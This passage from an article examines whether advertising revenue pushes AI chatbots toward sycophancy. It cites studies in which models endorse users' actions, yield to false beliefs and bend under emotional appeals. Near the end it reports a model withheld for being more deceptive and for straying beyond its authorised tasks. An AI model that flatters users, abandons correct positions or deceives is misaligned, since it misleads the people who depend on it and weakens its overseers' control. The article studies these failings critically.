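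One earlier result fits the claim better. Of the 11 models Cheng's group tested, a Llama model approved of users' actions most often, at 55 percentage points above the human rate. Its developer, Meta, makes most of its money from advertising. But even the model that approved least often, Mistral-7B, was 38 points above the human rate, according to a chart in The Decoder.

General ability doesn't explain the differences between models well. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on general tests but broke the design code more often, and letting models reason for longer didn't help. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in.

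Training method seems to matter. Tang and colleagues also tested two small Olmo models of the same size, made by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, that differ in their later training. One gave in to a user's stereotype in 44% of conversations and the other in 62%. Both gave in to false beliefs about 90% of the time, so a model can be very sycophantic even when its developer has no profit motive.

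These samples are too small to separate the effect of revenue from the effects of skill, size or training. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 replies, but from only four companies. If two of the four carried advertising, they would be the two most sycophantic by chance one time in six, even if advertising had no effect. The three comparisons also leave out Replika, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, which depend far more on users' attachment. We therefore don't know whether commercial pressure predicts which companies will be more sycophantic.

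### What advertising changes

It may be easier to study one company before and after it changes how it earns money. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by 31 August the ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). OpenAI uses the content of conversations to choose ads but states that the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. That commitment doesn't clearly cover sycophancy, because a company could keep advertisers from influencing its chatbot's answers and still earn more by making the chatbot so agreeable that people talk to it for longer.

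So far the incentive looks small. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so advertising earns roughly $1 per user a year, or 8 cents a month. If a more agreeable ChatGPT made people talk 20% longer, and advertising income rose in proportion, OpenAI would gain less than 2 cents per user each month, far below the $0.50 in the invented example. The amount varies widely between users, since many subscribers see no advertisements and heavy users of the free plan bring in more. The incentive will also grow with the business. At ten times the current advertising income, the gain would be 17 cents per user each month.

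Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a chatbot platform that carries advertising, though it doesn't cover sycophancy. In their model, advertising makes answers less useful, but it also gives the company a reason to improve them, because a chatbot that understands a request better can match advertisements to it. Users are sometimes best off with a moderate limit on advertising, since a total ban would remove money that pays for free service. That matters for people who use a free chatbot because they can't afford therapy. But advertising may also make them confide less. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI assistants, in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if advertising were introduced.

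Outsiders could test part of this on ChatGPT. When advertisements launched in February, people on the free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could send descriptions of the same quarrels from free accounts with and without advertisements to see whether OpenAI treats the two groups differently. To detect a change that affected everyone, they would need saved replies from before February and a comparison with rivals that had not introduced advertising.

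### Have the fixes lasted?

Newer models so far don't seem more sycophantic than older ones, though we would expect them to be if competition steadily weakened resistance to sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

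Huang and colleagues found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all improved across generations, though Claude Opus barely changed between February and September 2026 (30.8% to 28.6%). The researchers had published their opening messages in May, so companies could have trained on them. But the newest OpenAI and xAI models also did best on a private set of longer conversations.

This is fairly good evidence that erosion isn't inevitable, at least for general assistants, but it is less reassuring about the apps people use. Conlon and Schwardmann reached the 102 models through programming interfaces, where Klem and Peters found less sycophancy than in the apps for three of the four companies they tested. A company could keep its underlying model steady while making its consumer app more agreeable. Klem and Peters tested the apps at only one point in time, so they can't show whether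 this is happening.

Resistance can also be weak without having eroded. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave in to 25% of false beliefs within five turns and 65% within 25 turns. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with models weakening their position, which happened in 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user made one. People who use a chatbot for emotional support are likely to make such appeals without meaning to manipulate it.

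OpenAI overruled its expert testers in April 2025 and released the flattering update, but it has since shown that it will sometimes hold back a product because of test results. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

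The two decisions aren't closely comparable. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Those faults would worry business customers, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have supported the delay. A harder test would be a model that showed little deception but had become more sycophantic, and whose users returned more often because of it.
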